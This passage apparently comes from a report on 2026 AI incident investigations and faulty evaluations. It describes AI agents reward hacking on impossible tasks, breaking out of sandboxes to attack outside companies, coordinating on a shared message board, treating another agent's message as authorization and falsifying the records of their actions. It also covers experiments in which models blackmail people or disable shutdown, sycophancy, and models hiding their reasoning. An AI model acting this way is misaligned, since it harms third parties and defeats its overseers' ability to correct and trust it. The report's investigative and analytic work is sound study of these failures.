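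Anthropic also showed individual results from the run to separate copies of Mythos 5, without the earlier history. These copies were much more likely to see signs of a real system. Anthropic concluded that the original run involved biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify what it is doing.

The newest model's decision to stop its attack, which Anthropic had listed in July among its reasons for cautious optimism, turned out to be weaker evidence than it had seemed. When Anthropic restarted this internal research model from earlier points in its run, the model continued the attack in most cases, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

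By September, Anthropic had replaced the July judgment with a finding of biased reasoning and recklessness, in varying degrees. Its main mistake in July was giving three incidents the same label. They shared a misconfiguration, but the models contributed to them in different ways. Anthropic's order of concern has since reversed. Opus 4.7 looked worst in July, but Anthropic is now most worried about Mythos 5. In the fourth incident, an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task, which suggests that the lack of an exit contributed. Anthropic has not yet studied that case as deeply.

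Whether a harmful action was a mistake or misalignment matters because the remedies differ. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, calls the action a mistake if the system did not realize it was causing harm, and misalignment if the system knew it was violating the user's intent. A simple filter may be enough to prevent a mistake. A model that means to get around its developer will also get around the filter, so the developer needs stronger and more expensive protection.

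Opus 4.7 fits neither definition, because it knew the company was real but apparently thought the attack was allowed. Whether Mythos 5 fits depends on what it believed, which nobody can observe directly. Anthropic's term "recklessness" is useful for these in-between cases. OpenAI's agents are easier to classify, because their instructions permitted one route to the flag and they attacked Hugging Face after writing that doing so was out of scope.

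### Reward hacking, persistence and impossible tasks

OpenAI has called its models' behavior misaligned, so the argument about its account is over what caused the misalignment. OpenAI identifies four patterns: reward hacking (earning a reward in an unintended way), persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorized communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. It adds that its usual safeguards were missing and that staff were slow to escalate early warnings. The technical report describes the incident as "a rare and unexpected confluence of events".

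There is good evidence that the impossible tasks were a contributing factor. Tasks that no OpenAI model had solved dominated the message board, so without them agents would have had much less to discuss. The evidence on persistence is less clear. Agents that used more reasoning were more likely to join the board, but a longer run also gives an agent more time to find it.

The technical report's best evidence on how training shaped the behavior comes from two examples. OpenAI asked one agent to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but the agent found a way to reach the original and copied it. Another had to give a social media post a particular time but had no way to set one, so it took control of its machine and changed the time that way. Both agents earned a reward. This kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the research model. That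 makes training a plausible cause, though the increase can't show how much these rewards contributed to the events of July.

The training record also makes the confluence look less unexpected. On 8 May, an agent in training received a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach, and after repeated attempts it attacked the shared service. A broken task, a persistent model and a vulnerable service had already combined two months before the break-in. The first message board followed within days. The research model then trained while the board and internet access were available, so the uncontained failure became part of its training. OpenAI mentions this only in passing, but it may be one of the more important factors.

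OpenAI and the outside investigators also describe the agents' motive differently. OpenAI says that looking up solutions online was a primary driver. Greenblatt found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scoring program worked, since many were already confident that their tasks were impossible. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by taking part in experiments to gather information for the rest, which a simple account of reward hacking would not predict. The difference affects the remedy, because removing the answers from the internet would not stop agents looking for clues about the scoring program. OpenAI's summary also discusses the agents' reasoning about the scoring program at some length, so the two accounts differ more in emphasis than in fact.

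*OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes OpenAI for treating the problem as mostly prosaic and for including almost none of the models' reasoning in its report. The second criticism is accurate for the technical report, but the summary OpenAI published the same day quotes a good deal of reasoning. In one passage, an agent decides that it should not harm real infrastructure and pauses. Another agent posts a message telling it to go ahead within six minutes, which the first agent treats as authorization.

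The first complaint is stronger. Each of the four patterns was familiar, but their combined result was much less so. More than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in, although agents recognized the attack as out of scope and unethical. A few refused, and some tried to prevent the transfer of private data. OpenAI doesn't explain what distinguished them from the majority, and that explanation might be more useful than further examples of cheating.

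### What experiments can settle

The most informative experiments change one thing and run the model again. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* collects ten cases in which alarming behavior turned out to have a more benign explanation. In one, when people were about to delete Claude Opus 4.1, it blackmailed them in 86% of runs. The rate fell to 18% when researchers removed an instruction telling the model to consider what the situation meant for its ability to pursue its goals. In another, models disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down, apparently to protect themselves. They stopped once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing their work.

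The post also describes a more complete investigation of Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier model from Moonshot. The model had to add an automatic check to some software and save the change. The check found many existing errors, and in 13% of runs the model bypassed it instead of fixing them. When the researchers reduced the number of errors, the model cheated less, as one would expect if it was avoiding work. They then let it choose how closely a reviewer would examine its work, and it didn't choose the narrower review more often after cheating. They concluded that the model was lazy, with no substantial evidence of misalignment, but warned that it might have recognized or misunderstood the test.

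OpenAI ran a similar comparison after its incident. In preliminary experiments, it found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold with the instructions and software that OpenAI's customers use. This is good evidence that the setup mattered, but not that the tendency has gone, since the same model behaves badly again without those instructions. OpenAI had stopped running the research model by 25 July, so the experiments may have used a different model from the one that led the attack.

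Explaining the role of training requires either searching the training records or training another model. Anthropic took the second approach in August, training a model on 80 environments in which earlier models had cheated or reviewers had found that cheating was possible. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its sandbox and attack outside systems. It also tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. Neither the model before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models did anything as severe.

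The experiment is stronger evidence than a rising rate because the researchers controlled what changed. It shows that training on flawed tasks can produce such behavior, but not that it did so in Anthropic's own incidents. The experiment used a high concentration of flawed tasks, whereas Anthropic's April review of its regular training environments flagged just over a tenth of them for faults of any kind, including tasks that were merely broken.

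Anthropic's search of its training records was less conclusive. The company found examples of biased reasoning, but they did not become more common as training went on, so it doubts that training directly rewarded the habit. It could not identify a single root cause. Both results could be true if flawed tasks encouraged the recklessness and something else produced the biased reasoning, but nobody has shown this. METR suggests removing parts of the training data and comparing the resulting models, which might separate the two explanations but would be expensive.

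Even good experiments leave some questions open, because investigators can't rerun an attack against a live company and have to simulate the systems the model encountered. Anthropic did this with two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. In a replica of the Mythos 5 scenario, both took harmful actions substantially less often than Mythos 5 had. They took those actions only after stating that the environment was simulated, which it was. The experiment therefore can't show whether they would also excuse harmful actions this way on the real internet.

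No experiment reveals a motive directly, and several motives can lead to the same action. *Model Incrimination*, a paper on these methods, accepts an explanation only when independent experiments support it. Predicting what the model would do in other situations is even harder. *Methodology for inferring propensities of LLMs*, by a researcher at AISI, argues that such predictions require a model of how AI systems make decisions.

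### Where the chain of thought misleads

Forlini reported in July that outsiders wanted to know how the model had rationalized its behavior. The chain of thought is a very good source of hypotheses about this. When testers once gave Claude Opus 4.5 fake defamatory material about Anthropic, the model invented search results, which looked like an attempt to protect the company. A closer look showed that the model had taken the material for a trick to manipulate it. Few investigators would have thought to test that explanation without reading what the model wrote.

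A model's own statements are weak evidence of why it acted. Mythos 5 wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, but at several points it noted that its next step would work whether the environment was simulated or real. This suggests that its stated belief had little influence on its actions. When researchers questioned it afterwards, its answers were inconsistent, and it admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see the answer. Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found only weak signs of a mismatch between what it stated and what it represented internally.

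A model's statements deserve more weight when they count against it than when they excuse it. When an OpenAI agent wrote that an attack was unauthorized and then took part, it had no apparent reason to write this unless it had recognized the problem. A claim to be in a simulation is harder to interpret, because a model might write it out of belief or to justify continuing. OpenAI's agents were also unusually unguarded in their reasoning. They put great effort into falsifying the records of their actions but made no apparent effort to alter their reasoning, perhaps because they assumed that the grader would not read it.

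A model that reads another model's reasoning can adopt that model's point of view. In one example from Greenblatt, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and gave it an innocent description. GPT-5.6 Sol's analysis of the transcripts did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change. A report that relies on such summaries may repeat the attackers' excuses without anyone deciding to accept them.

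### Blamelessness for something that is neither employee nor tool

A blameless postmortem assumes that the people involved meant well. Anthropic cited this tradition in July and wrote that it would approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone". This was a sensible way to treat Irregular, whose cooperation Anthropic needed. But assuming good intentions is a poor way to investigate a model, because an investigator has to find out whether the model knew it was doing harm.

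Treating the model as an ordinary tool leads to a different error. When a database fails, investigators look at its settings and who chose them, not at whether the database had good reason to think it was authorized. Anthropic's July account nearly stopped there. A developer that did stop there would have sealed the sandbox but learned nothing about biased reasoning.

Finding fault with a model does not clear the company that trained it. Unlike an employer, who doesn't create an employee's character, a developer shapes its model's behavior and decides how to test it. OpenAI's summary describes dangerous actions that "no human directed". No human directed the attack on Hugging Face, but people at OpenAI designed the training, ran the evaluation without the usual safeguards and let an earlier run continue on 27 June.

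One practical reason for blamelessness does apply to models. Employees who expect punishment hide what they know, and training can have a similar effect on a model's chain of thought. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* cites Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that penalizing models for reasoning about reward hacking can lead them to hide the behavior. If a developer responds to an incident by training the model not to write incriminating sentences, the misconduct may continue without that evidence of it. A developer can also train on the chain of thought by accident, as Anthropic discovered this spring it had done in a fraction of its training runs. A report that quotes a model's reasoning should therefore state whether training had rewarded or penalized what the model wrote there.

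## Reports on evaluations that gave the wrong answer

An evaluation can finish without incident and still produce a wrong score. Developers use scores to decide which safeguards a model needs, so a wrong score can cause harm long after the test. A report on this kind of failure has to explain what was wrong with the tasks or the grading, and which decisions relied on the score.

### How a score goes wrong

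Some tasks have no solution. ExploitGym gives a model a real software flaw and asks it to take control of the program, but some flaws can only crash it. Greenblatt and the METR researchers call these tasks effectively "broken" and say ExploitGym's developers included them unintentionally, because it isn't always easy to tell whether a flaw can be exploited.

Grading software can also fail. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) examined a public leaderboard where a general-purpose agent trailed a specialized one by 13 points on airline customer-service tasks. The general agent often ended its conversations in a way that did not trigger the grader, so the leaderboard recorded about half of its attempts as failures without grading them. When Liu graded those attempts, the gap closed.

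A model may have seen the answers during training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 programming tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One task required a setting missing from the instructions, and the model's chain of thought referred to the software version that had introduced that setting.

A model may also notice that it is being tested. *The Evaluation Differential* cites Anthropic's documentation, in which Claude Opus 4.7 voiced suspicion that it was being tested in roughly 9% of the transcripts from one alignment evaluation. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that AI systems are typically aware of being tested and behave better when they are.

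Research is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites an experiment by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026), who found that voicing a suspicion of being tested had little effect on how open-weight models behaved. It also cites an earlier experiment in which reasoning about being tested did reduce covert misbehavior. In a third experiment, models trained on documents about evaluation design scored safer without mentioning a test, so counting mentions can miss the problem. Nobody knows how to correct a score for this error. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) proposes narrowing the safety claim instead, so that a developer might claim only that a model behaves well in settings that resemble its tests.

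Finally, the developer may have no test for the fault at all, as OpenAI discovered in April 2025.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

That month OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT, and the new version was noticeably sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how OpenAI came to release the update.

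Before the release, OpenAI ran its standard test sets and an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. The test results were generally good, and the users seemed to like the model. None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for a while. Some expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behavior "felt" slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the test results and the users' response, and released the update. It now describes that decision as "the wrong call".

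The A/B test was also not fully independent of the model's training, because it relied partly on the same kind of user rating. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks this probably made the model more agreeable, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. If those ratings rewarded flattery in training, they would also have made a flattering model look good in the test.

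OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it was clear something was wrong, and that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Willison (2025) called the company's first explanation "relatively thin". OpenAI published a longer account on 2 May, which Willison likened to a good outage postmortem.

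The comparison is mostly fair. OpenAI admits that it overrode a warning, which companies seldom volunteer. It promises to let behavior problems block a release even when the metrics look good, and to add tests for sycophancy. But the account contains no measurement of the fault. OpenAI could have run a new sycophancy test on both the faulty version and the one it restored. Readers would then have known how much the model had changed, and whether the new test could catch the same fault again.

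### A benchmark withdrawn, then its replacement

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming tasks taken from open-source projects. A model reads a description of a problem and changes the code, and it passes if the new code satisfies tests it cannot see. OpenAI published the set in August 2024, after experts reviewed 1,699 older tasks to remove the faulty ones.

By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or from the tasks. It picked 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. On 23 February OpenAI reported that 59.4% of them had serious flaws. Some hidden tests required a specific function name that the task description never gave, and others checked for fixes to additional bugs that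 the description didn't mention.

The engineers audited only tasks that models tended to fail, so the 59.4% represents about 82 of the 500 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI checked all 500 for leaked answers by having GPT-5 question one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three could recite the original programmers' fix or the exact wording of some tasks. Unfair tests lower scores, while remembered answers raise them. OpenAI stopped publishing scores on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-Bench Pro.

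OpenAI withdrew that recommendation later the same year in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter had flagged 286 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents supervised by a researcher found 200 of those tasks broken, and human engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* notes that the testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark after catching models copying solutions from the projects' version histories.

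OpenAI explains its method well and plainly retracts its earlier advice, but it gives no corrected scores for either benchmark. Corrected scores matter because the published ones may include passes on broken tasks. The best models had reached 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solved every sound task and no others would score about 70%, so the best models must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Lax tests would explain some of those passes, since the engineers found that some tests accept incomplete fixes.

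The effect on safety decisions is also unclear, because neither post says whether any release relied on the faulty scores. OpenAI tracks coding ability under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for assessing severe risks, and acknowledges that flawed evaluations can misrepresent "safety cases", the arguments that a model is safe enough to use.

### METR's correction to its time horizons

METR publishes a widely followed estimate of how long a task AI models can handle. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. To find it, METR fits a curve to the model's results:

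p = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the chance of success on a task of length *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply *p* falls as tasks get longer. The function σ turns any number into a probability and equals one half at zero, so *p* is 50% when *t* equals *h*.

METR's software had been penalizing large values of β, which made every curve slightly too flat. For a strong model, this raised the horizon. If a model passes 90% of one-hour tasks, its horizon is 9 hours with natural logarithms and a β of 1. With a β of 0.9, the horizon that fits the same result is about 11.5 hours.

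METR fixed the mistake on 3 March 2026 and recorded the fix in one line of the update log on its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A detailed note followed on 20 March (METR, 2026). The correction cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and left Claude Opus 4.6, then the leader, at 11 hours 59 minutes. The note's writer then looked for other problems, because one mistake makes others more likely. Leaving out the publicly available tasks, a defensible choice, would have cut Opus 4.6's horizon by another 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes, which is a larger change than the correction made.

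This is the most useful of the three accounts for anyone who relied on the old numbers. METR charts every model before and after the fix and publishes its data and code, so outsiders can redo the calculation. It does not explain how the mistake was discovered or list any decisions based on the old figures. The error overstated the 50% horizon of recent models, so a developer relying on that figure would have been too cautious. But it understated the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five, and a developer relying on that figure might not have been cautious enough.

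### Recalculating ExploitGym

In May, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) warned in *ExploitGym* that some of their tasks might be impossible and that they did not have a working solution for every task. Two of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI. *Brief notes on the OpenAI/Hugging Face incident* reports that the benchmark's authors estimated by email that between 60% and 70% of the tasks are solvable with the usual security defenses switched off.

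The best model in the paper, Claude Mythos Preview, solved 157 of the 898 tasks with the defenses off, or 17%. Counting only the tasks estimated to be solvable, its score would be roughly 25% to 29%, so including impossible tasks in a test of dangerous skills can make a model look safer than it is.

The grader can also cause the opposite error, a score that is too high. When Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, it captured 210 flags, but only 120 by the intended route. A grader that checked only for the flag, as OpenAI's internal version did, would have raised the model's score by three quarters. This may be why OpenAI's models have at some point solved 78% of the tasks, more than the benchmark's creators thought possible, although the creators may have been too pessimistic.

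*Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) advises testers to suspect a broken task or grader when every attempt fails, before concluding that the model is incapable. OpenAI says it identified its 198 unsolved tasks as part of its investigation into the break-in. If it had applied this rule beforehand, it could have removed the tasks that most occupied the agents on the message board.

### What a correction should contain

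A report on a wrong score needs the old and corrected results for every model, because an average can hide most of the effect. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (2026) describes a scoring fault whose correction cut the overall pass rate from 94.3% to 65.5%. Individual models' scores fell by 24 to 34 points, and the leading group changed. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) has a good format, listing each model's original score, new score, change in score and change in rank. It gives results with all flagged tasks removed and with only those with major flaws removed, so readers can see how much the results depend on the auditor's judgment.

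Corrections also need checking. Liu found that regrading software had misread four files because of a fault and lowered their scores by 59 to 82 points without displaying an error.

The report should also list every document that used the old result, starting with the developer's own release announcements and safety assessments. Outsiders reuse scores too. For example, the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* presents the benchmark's results on a public dashboard, and its readers may never see OpenAI's retraction.

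Above all, the report should state whether any safety conclusion changes, even if none does. An invented example shows why this takes some care. A hacking evaluation has 100 tasks, and the developer has promised to add extra safeguards before releasing any model that scores 50% or more. A model passes 54 tasks. An audit then finds that 12 of the tasks are impossible, and that the grader wrongly passed the model on 8 of the others.

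| What the developer corrects | Passes | Tasks counted | Score | Extra safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54 | 100 | 54% | Required |
| Only the grading | 46 | 100 | 46% | Not required |
| Only the impossible tasks | 54 | 88 | 61% | Required |
| Both | 46 | 88 | 52% | Required |

If the developer fixed only the grader, it would drop safeguards that the fully corrected score still requires. But the margin is small. With 88 tasks, chance could move the score by about 10 points either way, and if the model had originally passed 51 tasks, the full correction would have given it a score of 49%.

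The developer also has to explain what the threshold meant. If it chose 50% because a model that can solve 50 such tasks is dangerous, 46 falls short. If it meant half of the achievable score, the model is over the threshold. The developer should settle this before recalculating, or it will be tempted to choose the reading that lets it release the model.

### Who notices a wrong score

One would expect companies to report measurement failures less often than break-ins, because a wrong score has no obvious victim. Nobody has counted the reports, and the available evidence is thin. The AI Incident Database's *ExploitGym* page listed the Hugging Face break-in but not the impossible tasks, though that is only one entry. The sycophancy case fits the expectation better. It affected ChatGPT's own users, the press took an interest, and OpenAI published a full account within a week of completing the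 release.

OpenAI withdrew its support for two benchmarks and METR corrected its time-horizon estimates even though no victim was demanding an explanation, and academic researchers regularly publish audits of other people's tests. But those cases mostly involve public benchmarks, which outsiders can check. Liu found the grading errors using only files that the leaderboards had published. When a developer writes its own tests and keeps the transcripts private, outsiders can't regrade them, and those tests may decide whether a model is released.

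Even the developer may not know that an evaluation is faulty. OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified because scores had almost stopped rising, which made the tasks look suspicious. A fault that steadily raised scores would give OpenAI's staff much less reason to look.

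## Who should write the report

Developers write most of the reports on failed evaluations because they hold the transcripts, but they also have the most to lose from what the transcripts contain. The organization that the model attacked, the firm that ran the test, independent researchers or a government investigator could also write a report. None of these parties has both complete evidence and nothing at stake, so after a serious incident readers are better off with several accounts to compare.

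### The developer

Outsiders need the developer's help to learn the prompt, the model's reasoning, the details of its training and which employees saw which warnings. The developer can also run the model again. Anthropic changed its mind about Mythos 5 after experiments that an outsider could not have done without the company's transcripts.

A developer also has a product to sell, competitors who want to know how it trains its models, and sometimes a lawsuit to defend. On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI in California over the Hugging Face break-in. The group accuses the company of violating the state's computer-access law and wants a court order rather than damages, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", but its lawyers now have reason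 to check every sentence it publishes about the incident.

Developers' record of reporting on themselves in 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's first notice left out the early warnings, though its full report included them. Anthropic withdrew a conclusion that had favored its own models. It also released the transcript of the Mythos 5 attack so that other researchers could build on its analysis. Releasing a transcript is about the best check a self-reporting company can offer, but Anthropic did so for only one of its four incidents.

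Readers should be most careful with what a developer writes about its own staff. Transcripts show what agents did, but the public has only OpenAI's account of why its staff let a run continue on 27 June and restarted the evaluations on 7 July.

### The affected organization

A victim can contribute a detailed record of the attack. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions between 9 and 13 July, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. The reconstruction starts two days before agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers, so it covers the preparations as well as the break-in.

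A victim has its own interests, such as reassuring customers, and may prefer to describe how sophisticated the intruder was rather than how weak its defenses were. Hugging Face was less able to do this once OpenAI also had a record of the same events.

Few victims could do what Hugging Face did. Some of Anthropic's victims had not noticed the intrusion, and a small business may not have the logs or staff to reconstruct an attack. A developer should therefore give each affected organization the part of the record that concerns it, and let it correct the draft report or publish its own version.

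### The firm that ran the test

Irregular built the environment in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached the internet by mistake. Each developer can examine only its own runs, but Irregular could report when the connection opened, how many customers it affected and how many runs took place while it was open. Anthropic has not published the number of its own runs in that period.

In July, Anthropic wrote that Irregular had worked with it on the review and was also conducting its own investigation. The public has learned about the faulty environment mainly from Irregular's customers. Irregular would have to discuss those customers in its own report, and a firm that depends on a few large clients won't be eager to explain publicly which of them misunderstood what. Developers could partly solve this problem by giving evaluators a contractual right to publish their own accounts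 of incidents.

AISI is also an evaluator, and it reported its own failure promptly and in detail. As a government body, it has no clients to lose, though it needs developers' cooperation.

Evaluators may also be tempted to write about the model when the fault was in their own setup. Frontier Security had misconfigured its sandbox, but its warning after the incident was about Kimi K3.

METR, which holds confidential material from several developers, published a notice on 31 August about two security incidents of its own. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An organization that asks to see companies' confidential material ought to publish notices like this one.

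### METR and Redwood at OpenAI

The most substantial outside account of 2026 came from Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR. They agreed terms with OpenAI on 29 July, eight days after the company's first announcement, and started work in its offices that evening.

OpenAI had planned for them to stay two days. It invited them back on 5 and 6 August, after their first draft raised questions about how OpenAI had selected the data, and again on 15 and 16 August to fill the gaps in the transcripts. Over the six days, they received more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board, as well as the roughly 1,300 transcripts, and spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

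The investigation had seven questions:

- Which models took part, and what were they for?
- What instructions did the agents have?
- What were the main events, and in what order?
- How did the agents reason, and how did their reasoning change?
- Did they try to conceal what they were doing?
- Did they work together, and how?
- Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute?

Six of these resemble questions on METR's own list for such investigations, and OpenAI asked for the last one. OpenAI also set the dates the investigation would cover. It chose to start on 26 June because a model first gained administrator access to the shared service that day, and to end on 13 July because that was the day of the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. The investigation therefore excluded the message boards of May and the later break-ins on OpenAI's own network. It also didn't cover the effectiveness of OpenAI's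 safeguards, the extent of the damage or the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry.

The investigators could request data but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also couldn't question the research model that had led the attack, which OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't access either.

METR took no payment, which is its usual policy, but it accepted free use of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze the transcripts. Greenblatt puts the value at roughly $400,000. METR could use the access only for the investigation, so it probably created less of a conflict of interest than a fee would have. METR's need for future access creates a more serious conflict.

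OpenAI saw drafts of the investigators' report, could remove anything not already public, and gave feedback that led to changes in emphasis and tone. OpenAI also drew on the investigators' work for its own report, which came out the same day, but the investigators did not see that report before publication. They could not vouch for anything in it, so readers should not treat the two reports as one verified account.

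### What the outsiders added

The investigators found that the cooperation involved about 1,200 agents on the message board and about 700 in the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents were copies of the research model and 5% were GPT-5.6 Sol, though the investigators could not rule out that other models played a small part.

They also showed how organized the agents were. One agent acted as coordinator and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board during its active periods. The agents that received them often passed work on to others. Of 30 agents the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point worked on something that originated with the coordinator. By the afternoon of 11 July, about 60% of the traffic on the board concerned Hugging Face.

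A developer that thinks of the incident as hundreds of separate models cheating would respond by working on each model's honesty. The evidence of coordination suggests that cutting the agents off from one another would also have helped, because the group reached some milestones that even a long-running agent probably could not have reached alone. However, the investigators note that the agents never found the general way of cheating they were looking for, and that the cooperation may have distracted them as often as it helped.

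The investigators thought the agents attacked more to learn about the scoring program than to search for solutions, the motive OpenAI had emphasized. Greenblatt also reports that some agents joined the attack to get credentials or computers that the group could share.

An independent account also lets readers check other people's claims. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, for example, reported that the agents had hidden their behavior from OpenAI's human workers. The investigators found that the agents were trying to fool the automated scorer and only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people.

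### Objections to the terms

Critics focused on what the investigators had not been allowed to examine. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) called the investigation incomplete and limited in scope when reporting that Senator Josh Hawley had opened his own inquiry. Arnold and Llerena, the lawyers who had criticized the narrow reporting laws, pointed out that everyone known to have examined the incident did so with OpenAI's consent. A harsher complaint is that OpenAI chose the limits and then took credit for an independent investigation.

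The complaint is fair about the exclusions. An outside check is most valuable where the developer has the strongest reason to protect itself. Here that was the missed warnings and the decision to restart the evaluations, and the investigators had no mandate to look at either. But OpenAI later relaxed some of its limits by letting the investigators return twice and giving them far more transcripts than they had started with.

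The investigators argue that bringing in outsiders early is very valuable, even under imperfect terms. OpenAI was still working out what had happened when they arrived, and they think the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". It does in one respect, since no law required OpenAI to admit anyone. But other companies that invite outside investigators can just as easily copy the exclusions.

The investigators admit in a footnote that they knew a damaging report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected judgment calls they made while drafting, editing and redacting it. They stand by their substantive conclusions. Readers can allow for some softening of tone, but they can't tell which passages it affected.

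An investigator with no legal powers depends on companies inviting it back. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* that its need for good relationships with companies had influenced the design of an earlier project, which allowed participants to withdraw without public notice. METR can reduce this pressure by being open about it and refusing fees, but can't remove it.

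### METR's investigation of Anthropic

In September, Anthropic announced that METR would investigate all four of its known incidents. The published terms are considerably more generous than OpenAI's.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | One | Four |
| Time allowed | Two days at first, six in the end | Eight weeks, which the two sides can extend |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July | Transcripts from outside the period of the incidents too |
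| Staff | Nine researchers interviewed | Employees may share confidential information |
| Report | 26 August | None in METR's list of updates on 23 November |

The arrangement had already led to the discovery of the fourth incident. A developer has good reason to read its records more carefully when it expects someone else to read them too.

If the eight weeks started when Anthropic announced the agreement, they ended in November. Anthropic wrote that it intended to give METR as much time as it needed, so the absence of a report doesn't mean anything has gone wrong. Anthropic plans to assess the transcripts from AISI's case separately.

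METR has published other work on Anthropic in the meantime, under terms that show how much the independence of a review can vary. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions. They had started before Anthropic announced a new policy of wider access for evaluators, so they expect different terms in future.

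In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR was free to state its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. If a report on the incidents were written under similar terms, readers could learn METR's conclusions without having much basis for judging them.

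### The dismissals at OpenAI

Outside investigators also depend on employees willing to talk to them. On 9 October, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the incident.

OpenAI said the three had committed a "breach of trust" and that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out, and gave no further public details. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that the company also sent staff an internal memo.

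The researchers give a different account. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. He replied that talking to METR was his job, and said he had been given no more detail. Balesni, who had been working with other companies on keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring, believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

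In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied being the source of a leak to the press. They wrote that they had followed the working norms of the time. If conduct considered normal a month earlier was now grounds for dismissal, they argued, everyone at the company would be "left guessing where the line is".

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the public statements whether Korbak shared something with METR that he shouldn't have or OpenAI punished him for being too helpful. Either way, an employee who has watched a colleague lose a job, apparently over contact with an investigator, will probably say less in the next investigation unless the rules are very clear.

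Anthropic's agreement addresses this problem by giving employees permission to share confidential information with METR. Any agreement with outside investigators should include a similar clause and specify what employees may not share. That would protect employees and give the company a clear rule to enforce.

OpenAI's work with outsiders was still being published after the dismissals. On 22 October, METR published the results of a three-week exercise in which one of its employees and one from Redwood looked for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several. Some or all of the exercise may have taken place before the dismissals, so it is weak evidence about how freely staff will talk now.

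### When lawyers run the investigation

Fear of lawsuits can shape a report before anyone starts writing it. In the United States, attorney-client privilege keeps a company's confidential communications with its lawyers out of court if their purpose is legal advice. A related rule protects documents that a company prepares because it expects to be sued. Companies therefore often have their law firms hire the technical investigators after a data breach, hoping that the findings will be protected too.

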